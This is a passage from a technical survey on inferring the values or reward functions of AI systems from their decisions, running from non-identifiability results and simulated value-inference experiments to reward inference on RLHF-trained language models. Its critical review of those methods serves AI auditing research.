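Amin and Singh concede that no real observer has this much control. In their more realistic version, the observer repeatedly chooses, from a limited set of environments, the one that is sure to exclude the most candidates. They tested the approach on a ten-by-ten grid, with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method was wrong by more than 5 on its worst square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to deal with unidentifiability, with the aim of generalising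 to new tasks.

Using a simulator or rewriting a language model's prompt gives an auditor some of the same freedom. But the method assumes that the system has the same reward in every environment, including those that look like tests, and that it always takes its best action.

### Bad values or bad planning

Inference from decisions depends on the assumption of optimal behaviour more than it appears to. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. They are writing about people, but the argument applies to any agent. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward.

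They construct three pairs that yield the same policy. Applied to the vehicle that damages one car to let an ambulance pass, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the vehicle does, 0 for anything else | Rational, and always gets what it wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the vehicle does, 0 for anything else | Anti-rational, and always does what it least wants |
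| Follows a fixed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |

The trick in the second row also works for realistic models. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the decisions unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. This holds in every environment, so staging more cases cannot distinguish the original pair from the reversed one. The result is consistent with Amin and Singh, who fix the planner in advance by assuming that the agent is optimal.

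Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which pair is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table each need only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite, since a twin adds only two minus signs.

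Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, without proof, that a sensible account of a person would be more complex than these three. It would have to quantify every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational and can change their minds about it.

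The conjecture is weaker for machines. A driving program might actually consist of a short search routine and a list of penalties, and that might also be the shortest description of what the car does. The true explanation would then tie with the three odd ones for simplicity. That is better than a wrong explanation being the simplest, but choosing by simplicity still would not identify the true one.

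In software, the twins can also differ only in notation. The ambulance vehicle adds up penalties and takes the smallest total, while another engineer might have added up rewards and taken the largest, and neither choice would be perverse. Separating the reward from its planner is dangerous, though. If a developer inferred the reversed reward and gave it to a new car with an ordinary planner, that car would do the opposite of the original. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without assumptions about the planner, acting on an inferred reward always risks a result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

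A milder form of the problem is more common, as with the robotaxi in the CBS report. Either bad priorities or bad manoeuvring could explain what the video shows, but they need different repairs. If the cause was bad priorities, better manoeuvring would not stop the car from blocking the ambulance.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. They think people often agree about one another's motives because people share such assumptions. An auditor of a self-driving car could start with the developer's account of how the planner works. Testing the car's steering in an empty car park would also help, but blaming poor parking on poor steering still requires the assumption, which few people would dispute, that the car was trying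 to park.

Looking inside the system can help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she is probably winning. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, an auditor could tell from her code which goal she had, provided that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. A neural network's internal variables are not labelled, so the auditor would first have to establish what they represent.

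### A very large penalty or an absolute ban

Moral philosophers face a related problem, because different theories can give the same verdicts. According to consequentialism, an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. Portmore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to "consequentialize" a rival theory by constructing a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the rival.

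*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe for turning a rival theory into a consequentialist one. The recipe treats anything that is morally relevant under the rival theory as part of the outcome, so a theory that forbids breaking promises becomes one that counts a broken promise as a bad outcome. If the ban is absolute, broken promises get "lexically prior" weight, which means that other considerations only break ties. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes a similar move, which turns an absolute ban on lying into an infinite disvalue that each agent places on their own lies.

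A driverless car that has never hit a person to avoid other damage may be following a ban on doing so, or it may rank hitting a person as worse than any other outcome. As long as the car always has an option that hits nobody, both rules lead to the same decisions, so an observer cannot tell from those decisions which rule it follows.

A large but finite penalty for hitting a person differs in principle from a ban. The ambulance decisions set no upper limit on the penalty, and staging cases with more cars at risk could only raise the lower limit. A single deliberate collision with a person would rule out a ban.

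Decisions involving risk provide a better test. Under the penalty model, with penalties *h* for hitting a person and *a* for blocking an ambulance, the car should accept up to an *a*/*h* chance of hitting someone to let one ambulance pass, and ten times that risk for ten ambulances. A ban on taking any risk would prevent the car from driving, so a workable ban needs a cut-off, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. The accepted risk would then stop rising at the cut-off, however many ambulances were waiting. An auditor could check this in a simulator by varying the risk and the number of ambulances separately, but would need to know what risk the car had estimated.

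Even a model that passed this test would describe the car's verdicts and not necessarily its reasons. Brown deliberately defines consequentialism in terms of verdicts, without claiming that acts are right because their outcomes are best. He considers the objection that a consequentialist copy of a theory does not make the original consequentialist, just as building a blue copy of a red house does not turn the red house blue. He replies by defining "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised. On that definition, any theory that says exactly one thing ought to be maximised is already consequentialist.

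The reward in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is whatever the behaviour maximises, so finding one does not show that the system ranks outcomes. Likewise, the norms that Kasenberg and colleagues inferred did not show that their reward-driven agents contained rules. This doesn't matter for predicting the present system, but it may matter after an update. If the update raises some other weight, that weight could outweigh a large penalty, whereas a hard-coded ban would stay intact.

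The rewriting also has limits. Brown requires a single ranking of outcomes whose top options are exactly the right ones in every choice, and he proves that this is possible only for theories that meet three conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A theory that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | The same options are right for everyone | You must not kill one person, even to stop someone else from killing two |
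| No moral dilemmas | Every choice includes a right option | Violating a right is always wrong, even when every option violates one |
| Dominance | If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, *y* is never right when *x* is available | Any option that is good enough compared with the best is right |

Agent neutrality, the requirement that a ranking of outcomes be the same for every agent, is a small obstacle for an observer, because a reward function can belong to one system. Brown's definition requires exactly one ranking to fit, and he rejects rankings that vary with the agent because if one of them fits, so do others. An auditor would recognise this as another case of non-identifiability.

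Moral dilemmas are also hard to detect from a record of decisions. Every option can be wrong under an ethical theory, but a vehicle in that position will still do something, even if it only stops.

Dominance is the condition whose violations an observer can detect. Sen's example of an agent that never takes the largest slice of cake violates it. So does Brown's example of a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the highest available well-being. If the options offer 100, 80 and 120, the rule permits 100 and 120. If 60 replaces the 120, it permits 100 and 80. The option worth 80 is permitted only in the second case, although the option worth 100 is permitted in both, which is impossible under a fixed ranking. An observer could find this by repeating the choice many times with each third option and noting which options the system ever takes. This result would rule out every fixed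 ranking, but it would not identify the theory behind the choices. Brown leaves risk out of his model for simplicity, so his proof does not cover the ambulance gamble.

### Keeping several models

An observer who cannot choose between models can keep all of them in a posterior. But if two models give every decision the same probability, the odds between them stay where the observer first set them, however many decisions are observed. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the observer must also assign probabilities to the possible planners before calculating how probable the behaviour is under a given reward.

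A posterior can therefore become very narrow because the observer left out rival models. For example, an observer who considers only rational planners might become almost certain about *a*/*c* without considering that the vehicle might be clumsy. The distribution is still useful for showing where the predictions of the included models differ, which helps the observer decide which case to stage next and which predictions to distrust.

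### Settling for prediction

An auditor might decide that the true values don't matter as long as the model predicts what the system will do. This is reasonable for the three planner-reward pairs, which make identical predictions. It is less convincing when the observer fits a model under one assumption about rationality and then applies that model to new situations.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when a method has unlimited data from one kind of agent but assumes the data came from another kind. The method passes their weaker test if the inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as the true reward. It passes the stronger test if the inferred reward also ranks every other policy in the same order.

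The assumption that the agent is optimal fails both tests if the agent makes any error. It fails even for an optimal agent that breaks ties consistently. If two detours are equally good and the car always turns left, a method that expects it to use every optimal action will conclude that the right-hand detour is worse.

The Boltzmann model tolerates more kinds of error. It passes the weaker test as long as the system takes its best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever pattern its mistakes follow. An observer who is unsure how rational a system is should therefore allow for noise. However, the model passes the stronger test only if its sole error is about how noisy the system is, and it can fail even the weaker test if a bias makes the system take its second-best action more often than its best.

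Mistakes about the discount rate are harder to avoid. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to them, and note that researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. For example, a vehicle might assign a penalty of 10 to blocking an ambulance and 7 to damaging a car, and discount penalties by a tenth for each step of delay. Blocking an ambulance five steps from now then counts as 5.9, so the vehicle will block the ambulance later rather than damage a car now. An observer who ignores discounting will infer that blocking an ambulance has the smaller penalty. When both harms are immediate, the observer will expect the vehicle to block the ambulance, but it will damage the car.

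An inferred reward may not carry over to a setting where actions have different results, even if all the observer's assumptions are correct. Skalse and Abate find that none of the standard models can guarantee that the reward will have the right optimal policies there. A change in starting point does not cause this problem, provided that the system could already reach all the same states. A model inferred on dry roads could therefore be reliable when the cars on those roads are arranged differently, but fail on ice.

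These results concern exact agreement, so they do not show how large the errors will be. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct policies, but leave that analysis for later work. They also note that some failures may disappear if the observer knows the reward has a restricted form. Such knowledge is not always enough, since the observer in the discounting example already knew there were only two penalties to find. An auditor who needs predictions for icy roads should therefore test the model on held-out decisions from icy roads, because a random sample of the dry-road record would not reveal the problem.

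## Experiments on simulated agents with known values

An auditor who infers a driverless car's reward function has no known correct answer to check it against. In a simulation, the experimenter specifies the agent's values, lets it act, applies an inference method to its behaviour and compares the inferred values with the specified ones.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues inferred values from the decisions of simulated firefighters and drivers. They ultimately want to learn people's values, but a program made every decision in these experiments, so the results are about recovering a machine's values.

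### What a value means and how much it counts

The model has two parts. A grounding function scores each option on every named value, which defines what a word like "efficiency" means in a given setting. A value system then ranks the options overall by how much each value matters to the agent, so two agents can agree on which route is more efficient and still choose different ones.

In the running example, a traveller chooses between the city centre and the highway. Efficiency is the negative of travel time, and sustainability is the negative of fuel used.

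| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This agent gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still takes the highway, the slower route, because it saves so much fuel. The weights also depend on the units. Measuring time in units half as long would double the efficiency scores, so a weight of 1 would have the same effect as a weight of 2 does now. Readers therefore need to know the scales to interpret "twice as important".

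For decisions that unfold over many steps, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a Markov decision process with several rewards at each step, one for each value. The score of a whole trip on a value is the sum of its scores along the way. An agent *j* then acts to maximise a weighted sum of the separate rewards:

$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_{i} w_{j,i}\, R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

Here $R_{v_i}(s,a)$ is the reward for value *i* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and $w_{j,i}$ is the non-negative weight that agent *j* gives to that value.

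### Learning the meanings, then the weights

The method learns the grounding function first, from comparisons between pairs of trips. Each comparison covers a single value and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between the two trips into a number between 0 and 1. The city route beats the highway by 0.3 on efficiency, which gives 0.57, and loses by 0.8 on sustainability, which gives 0.31. A neural network estimates a reward for each step, and the rewards are added up for each trip and put through the same formula. The algorithm adjusts the network until the results match the given numbers, then repeats the process for the next value.

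To predict choices correctly, the model needs to know how much better one trip is on each value, not only which trip is better. If the network learned that the highway's advantage in sustainability was 0.4 instead of 0.8, it would still rank the two routes correctly on each value. But with weights of 2 and 1, the city route's advantage in efficiency counts for 0.6, more than the highway's 0.4, so the model would predict the wrong route.

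Such precise comparisons are hard to get from people, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking for ratings on a scale instead. They also prove that if a value is a weighted sum of *p* known features, comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen trips determine it completely. That would be four trips in their road network, although they used a pool of 2,500.

The second stage keeps the grounding function fixed and uses IRL to find the agent's weights. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It then compares how often this imitation and the real agent would take each action in each state. If the real agent evacuates buildings more often than the imitation does, the algorithm shifts weight towards the values that evacuation serves. It repeats these steps until the frequencies match.

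### The simulated firefighters

The firefighter agent has seven actions available in a burning high-rise, and the building can be in any of 1,200 states. Its two values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving as many people as possible, even under hard conditions). With a fire intensity of 3 and poor knowledge of the building, evacuating people scores 0.4 on professionalism and 1 on proximity, while containing the fire scores 0.8 and 0.2. On these immediate scores alone, an agent that gives professionalism a weight of 0.2 and proximity a weight of 0.8 would evacuate, and one with the weights reversed would contain the fire, although the actual calculation covers 50 actions ahead.

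Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned the two groundings from 10,000 comparisons computed from the true rewards. They then recovered the weights of six agents, which ranged from all on proximity to all on professionalism, to within about 0.002 of the true values. The complete model also ranked at least 99% of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories as the agent's true value system would.

These results are excellent, but they relied on more information than any outside observer would have. The method used the agents' policies to calculate exactly how often they would take each action, while an observer would have to estimate those frequencies from a limited record. That could be difficult here, because the agents' overall results were similar. Over a run, the agent with all its weight on professionalism scored about 4.9 on that value, and the agent with none scored about 4.3.

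Recovering a grounding also does not show that it matches the value it is named after. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but in the accepted manuscript's table of rewards, good knowledge *lowers* the professionalism score for evacuating by 0.1. A method that recovered this reward perfectly would also recover the apparent slip as part of "professionalism".

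### When two values move together

The second experiment used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. The drivers had three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (a preference for slower roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The method reproduced the routes of all ten drivers exactly, apart from ties, but did not always recover their weights for the three values.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | Pairs of trips ranked correctly |
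|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues blame the correlation between fuel and time. For the same distance, a primary road takes less fuel and time than a residential street, so a driver who wants to save time usually saves fuel too. If the fuel and time scores were identical on every road, only the sum of their weights would affect the route, and no record of driving could reveal the individual weights. The real scores are correlated but not identical, so the routes narrow the possible split between the two weights but don't determine it exactly.

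The way the agents made choices may be another cause. The drivers always took their best route, whereas the firefighters chose with some randomness. Error-free choices reveal less about an agent's weights, even when the values are unrelated.

The errors matter most for the questions an auditor would ask. The driver in the last row gives no weight to sustainability, but the recovered model gives sustainability a weight of about 15%. Suppose a new bypass saves one unit of time but reduces comfort by one unit and uses two more units of fuel. The driver gains 0.67 and loses 0.33, so it takes the bypass. Under the recovered weights, it would gain 0.447 and lose 0.701, so the model predicts that it will avoid the bypass. An observer could easily miss this error given the model's 95% accuracy, because the test trips came from the same network, where fuel use and travel time are still correlated.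 To separate sustainability from time, the observer would have to add roads like the bypass to the simulator.

### What the weighted sum excludes

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their model as fundamentally consequentialist. The agent judges options by how well they serve its values, without imperatives or virtues. A norm can influence its decisions only through the norm's effects, for instance if breaking it sometimes leads to a state in which the agent is punished. The model does not cover an agent that refuses to break the norm even when nobody would notice, or one that considers sustainability only in densely populated areas. The researchers leave the latter case for future work.

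Weighted sums also allow any loss on one value to be offset by a large enough gain on another. Because no weight is negative, the model cannot represent a system that works against one of the listed values, though an auditor might particularly want to detect such a system.

The assumption about motives is even more restrictive for real systems. Agents in this model choose mainly by their values, and other goals only break ties. A delivery robot, however, spends most of its time trying to deliver things. If its record shows it hurrying past people who need help, an observer who doesn't include delivery as a competing goal will have to explain the hurry as a moral priority.

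Finally, every agent must share roughly the same grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this may not hold in a multicultural society. It could also fail for a single machine, such as a car whose software measures safety differently from how experts define it. The fitted weights would then not separate how much the car values safety from what it counts as safe.

### Rewards written as code

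The firefighter groundings were neural networks, which an observer can test but not easily read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the reward as a Python program. The method doesn't need a description of the task.

The search begins with recordings of an expert and of an agent that acts at random. The language model receives a sample of them and writes several candidate programs that each turn a state into a number. A fitness score measures how well a program gives high numbers to the expert's states and low numbers to the others. The search selects programs, favouring the fitter ones, and returns their code to the language model along with states that they scored incorrectly. The language model revises the code, and the search keeps the best old and new programs, then repeats the cycle. In some experiments, a new agent also trains on the best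 program so far, and its behaviour provides new examples for the next round.

One of the test environments was BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert recordings per task, the programs scored every expert state above every other state in recordings held back for testing. That is a fairly weak test, since many different rewards could separate an expert from an agent acting at random. Training new agents on the inferred rewards was a harder one:

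| Reward used in training | Success across the combined tasks | Success at opening the door that matches a key |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 95% | 79% |
| Inferred code | 92% | 35% |
| Neural-network method with 2,000 recordings per task | 31% | 20% |

Sapora and colleagues invented three tasks, including the key task, so that the language model could not have learned them from public code. In the other two, agents trained on inferred code did as well as those trained on the true reward, but both groups almost always failed.

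Readable code lets an observer find mistakes without waiting for the system to make them. For example, one program rewards setting a timer on an Android phone. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering the right digits, and 100 once the display shows the right duration. According to a comment in the code, the right duration counts even if the timer has not started, so a reader knows to test that case next.

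Sapora and colleagues also found programs that ignored the order in which an agent had to open two doors, and programs that rewarded picking up and dropping two balls without checking where they landed. They say that adding a recording of the wrong behaviour easily fixes such errors. A model of a care robot would have a similar error if it rewarded the robot for asking for consent and giving care in either order.

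Code is hard to interpret when the names in it are uninformative. In the program for a simulated hopping robot, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of "feature 0", which were typical of the expert, but the line of code beside it lowers the reward for them. A programmer can spot that mismatch and still not know what the robot is trying to do, because the name "feature 0" doesn't show what is being measured. The method also struggles with images and other raw sensor data, which would be a serious limitation for a driverless car.

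None of these tasks involved ethics. They were about coloured balls, doors, walking robots and clocks, where a language model's general knowledge helps it guess the goal. In an ethical task, the same knowledge could mislead the model into describing the ethics it expects of a care robot instead of the values behind that robot's decisions. An experimenter could check for this by simulating a robot with unusual values, such as one that respects refusals only in the morning, and seeing whether the code includes that condition.

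### Values that change

The experiments so far assumed that an agent's values stay the same. A deployed system's values may change, because its developer can update it and some systems keep learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several methods for modelling imperfect human choosers also assume a policy that never changes.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A firefighter agent repeatedly chooses between an option that scores 1 on professionalism and 0 on proximity, and another with those scores reversed. It gives all its weight to professionalism for 100 decisions, then, after an update, all its weight to proximity for another 100. A model with fixed weights that sum to one fits this even split by giving each value a weight of 0.5. The agent then faces a compromise option that scores 0.6 on both.

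| | Professional option | Proximity option | Compromise | Predicted or actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before the update | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Professional option |
| Agent after the update | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Proximity option |
| Fixed-value model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Compromise |

The fixed-value model predicts a choice that the agent would never have made. Testing the model on decisions held out at random from the whole record might not reveal this problem, because about half of those decisions will go each way, as the model predicts. The observer should hold out the most recent decisions instead.

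Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, fit a path of weights instead of a single set. In a contextual bandit, an agent faces a series of separate choices and can learn from the result of each one, which the observer does not see. At time *t*, the agent's weights centre on $\beta_t$. It draws a set of weights from a bell curve around that centre, scores the options and usually takes the one with the highest score. One version of the method assumes only that the centre moves gradually:

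$$\beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t \sim \text{Normal}(0, \Sigma_B)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_B$ sets how far the weights are likely to move between decisions. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights behind every decision and draws a smooth path through them. For each decision, it then proposes new weights near the path, tending to keep those that make the recorded choice more probable, and draws a new path through the revised weights. After many repetitions, the average of the paths is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

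For the firefighter, this method would put the early weights near professionalism and the late ones near proximity. It would probably spread the update over several decisions, because the formula makes a sudden jump very unlikely. The result also depends on $\Sigma_B$, which the analyst chooses. If it is tiny, the estimated weights barely change and the result resembles the fixed-value model. If it is huge, the method has to estimate the weights at each step almost entirely from one decision, which gives little information about several weights.

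Hüyük and colleagues studied human decisions about allocating livers, using records of patients registered for transplants between 1995 and 2020. They described each possible match between an organ and a patient by eight features, such as the patient's age. Nobody knows how the weights behind those decisions actually changed over time, so they also had seven simulated agents with known weights allocate organs, using features from the real records. One agent's weights were fixed, and the other six agents' weights changed. One of the six switched to the correct weights all at once, which is the closest case to a software update and breaks the assumption of gradual change. Another learned the correct weights and then partly forgot them.

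If the reward changes suddenly and rarely, it may be better to look for the points where it changes. One of Hüyük and colleagues' comparison methods detects likely change points and fits a separate reward to each stretch between them, which leaves less data for each fit. The method in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can instead include the assumption that the reward switches as few times as possible.

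The task is easier if the observer knows when the changes happened. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) recovers the goals of a simulated snake that chases food around a grid. New food appears at random whenever the snake eats, and the method receives the times when the food moved. An auditor with a list of software releases would have similar help, although the list might not identify the releases that changed the car's ethics.

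An observer who wants a running estimate of an agent's reward can also keep old evidence from outweighing new evidence. The algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) adjusts its estimate in steps of constant size, whereas many algorithms use shrinking steps. This lets it track a reward that changes abruptly, but the estimate never fully settles.

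An agent's behaviour can change without a change in its values. The path that Hüyük and colleagues fit describes the agent's beliefs about what produces good results, which they distinguish from the true reward. A doctor who starts giving more weight to a blood test may have learned that it predicts survival, while caring about survival as much as before. A car might start braking earlier because an update improved its estimate of injuries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) studies an agent whose reward stays fixed while it learns to pursue it. The method recovers that reward in simple motion-planning problems, but it must assume that the agent learns by stochastic gradient descent, a standard training procedure that improves a policy in small steps.

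### Agents built to fit the method

Success in a simulation shows that a method can recover an agent's values when the method's assumptions are true. In the firefighter experiment, they were true by construction. The agents combined their values by a weighted sum, the only form the method considers. They also turned rewards into actions by the same procedure the method uses to imitate them, so the experiment did not test the hard problem of telling bad values from bad planning.

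Testing a method on simulated agents is still useful, because a method that fails in simulation is unlikely to do better on a real car. Experimenters can also find weaknesses that they could not detect from real records. The weights recovered for the drivers reproduced every route, but some of these weights were wrong, which the experimenters could tell only because they knew the true ones.

A simulation cannot show that a real system's values have the same form as the simulated agent's. But it can show what happens when they don't, if the experimenter builds an agent that breaks the method's assumptions, as Hüyük and colleagues did with their abrupt learner. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test an agent with an absolute ban, or one that pursued a value missing from the list, though both would be easy to simulate. Such tests would be useful for learning whether the method gives an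 obviously poor fit for these agents or returns a plausible set of weights.

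## Experiments on language models trained toward a known objective

A language model is a harder test for these methods than a simulated firefighter, because nobody built it to choose by a weighted sum. Developers usually shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to score text as people would, then train the language model to produce text that scores highly. If researchers choose the reward themselves, they can give an inference method only the language model's outputs and check whether it recovers that reward.

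The check is less conclusive than it was for simulated agents. The simulated firefighters had exactly the values that the experimenters wrote down, but training a language model can fail, or can teach it something else that happens to score well. If the inferred reward differs from the training reward, the inference may be wrong, or the model may not have learned the intended objective.

Overlapping teams at Imperial College London carried out three studies of this kind. Their main target was toxicity, meaning insulting, hateful or obscene language. A classifier scores each text for toxicity, and the reward is the negative of that score.

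### Learning from pairs of outputs

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used the 70-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. Their method compares two continuations of the same prompt, $o^+$ from the model after RLHF and $o^-$ from the model before it. It assumes that the trained model would prefer its own output, and looks for a reward function that scores $o^+$ higher than $o^-$.

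The reward is a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations for a text, so learning it means finding the weights. If $x = \hat{R}(o^+) - \hat{R}(o^-)$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max(-x,\,-2x)$$

A pair that the reward ranks correctly by 3 points contributes −3 to the loss, and one that it ranks wrongly by 3 points contributes 6. Minimising the loss pushes the scores of the two outputs apart, with extra pressure against scoring the toxic one higher. In the main experiments, the penalty factor for wrong rankings was 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

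A small demonstration used prompts that ask for an adjective to describe someone. Before RLHF, 151 of the model's 500 adjectives were on a list of toxic words, and afterwards none were. Adding toxic examples to the inference data improved the inferred reward, but adding non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones made it worse. An observer therefore learns more from the contrast between toxic and non-toxic examples than from a larger number of examples.

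For the main test, Joselowitz and colleagues used the inferred rewards to classify 500 online comments, half of which people had labelled toxic.

| Model | Accuracy in the paper's main text | Non-toxic comments classified correctly | Toxic comments classified correctly | Accuracy implied by the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 84.2% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 410M | 88.5% | 74.0% | 95.2% | 84.6% |

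The abstract's figure of "up to 85%" matches the 84.6% in the last column but not the 88.5% in the main text. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One likely cause is the cut-off between toxic and non-toxic. The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so it doesn't determine where zero falls. The 70M reward gave harmless comments an average of 11.1 and toxic ones an average of 1.1, so a cut-off at zero misclassifies about half of the toxic comments as non-toxic. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads suggests that a cut-off midway between the two averages would give about 83% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger, close to the figures in the main text.

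An auditor who treated the zero point as meaningful would conclude that the smaller model tolerates half of all insults, but the data do not support that conclusion.

These accuracies are also the wrong measure for an audit, because they compare the inferred reward with human labels rather than with the training objective, which was the classifier. The 410M reward agreed with the classifier on only 72% of the test comments. A reward from a failed run, which called every comment non-toxic, agreed with the classifier on 64%. Where the 410M reward and the classifier disagreed, the reward matched the human labels slightly more often. That would be useful in a content filter, but it is not evidence that the method recovered the objective.

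It is also unclear how much of the good result, if any, came from a language model. Joselowitz and colleagues describe a training pool of 1,500 comments already labeled toxic or non-toxic, and say they meant to learn from "perfect demonstrations". The figures in the table therefore seem to show what the method would recover from a perfectly trained model. They also tried outputs from a real training run that had barely reduced toxicity. The reward inferred from the smaller model's outputs was the useless one described above, and the one inferred from the larger model's outputs caught 18% of toxic comments.

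Joselowitz and colleagues see this failure as a way to diagnose bad training. It could be, but an auditor who gets an uninformative reward cannot tell whether the training or the method failed. Measuring how often the model produces toxic text would test the training more directly.

The method did not settle on one reward either. Sixty passes through the data produced 60 candidates, and eight of the good ones performed about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The candidates varied because more than one reward fit the data. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variation as a strength that reflects the variety of human preferences, but it cannot reflect differences between people because a single classifier defined the objective. Some of the variation may not matter, since adding a constant to every score turns a reward for harmless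 text into a penalty for toxic text without changing which of two outputs scores higher.

### A distribution over rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, which Bou and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, the ambiguity is part of the answer. The method starts from the same kind of pairs but infers a posterior over rewards. The reward is again linear:

$$R_\theta(o) = \theta^{\top}\phi(o)$$

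Here φ(*o*) is the average of the language model's internal activations over the text, and θ is the list of weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta that provides most of the results, each list has 2,048 entries. Before seeing any data, the observer assumes that every weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so no feature starts out as more important than another. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that the trained model's output beats the baseline's:

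$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^{\top}(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and the constant α sets how consistent the choices should be. The resulting posterior has no simple formula, so the method approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

Bou and colleagues update the posterior in five rounds, using a fifth of the pairs in each. They measure its spread by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. Because the bell curves are separate, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the 2,048 variances. A lower value means a narrower posterior.

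On toxicity, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's output above the baseline's in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On helpfulness, where another reward model provided the objective, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

Perfect accuracy may not have been possible. The baseline models in the study gave toxic continuations to between 12% and 26% of a set of high-risk prompts, so many pairs probably contained no toxic text. To rank the texts in those pairs, the reward would have to use small differences in toxicity or some side effect of the training, such as blander wording. It did learn something about toxicity itself, because it separated toxic texts from harmless ones fairly well when it scored them one at a time.

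Bou and colleagues also describe the reward's probabilities as well calibrated, but their reported Brier score of 0.053 is hard to reconcile with a ranking error rate of 24.8%. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability forecast, and a forecast on the wrong side of 50% has a squared error of at least 0.25. If 24.8% of the rankings were wrong, the score should be at least 0.062, so the two figures must come from different forecasts or different labels.

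### Why the posterior shrank

The paper's central claim is that sequential updating reduces non-identifiability. The main evidence is a comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, where one round of inference gave a log-determinant of −196 and five rounds gave −897. Accuracy barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.2%.

Splitting the data into rounds cannot have this effect in exact Bayesian inference. For two batches of data,

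$$p(\theta \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid \theta)\,p(D_1 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

and the product is the same whether the observer multiplies the terms together at once or one at a time. The ambulance observer would have ended with the same posterior if all four decisions had arrived together.

The gap must therefore have another cause, probably the amount of data. In the appendix that reports the comparison, Bou and colleagues do not state how many pairs the single round used, but elsewhere they use "single-round inference" to mean the posterior after round one, which was based on only a fifth of the pairs.

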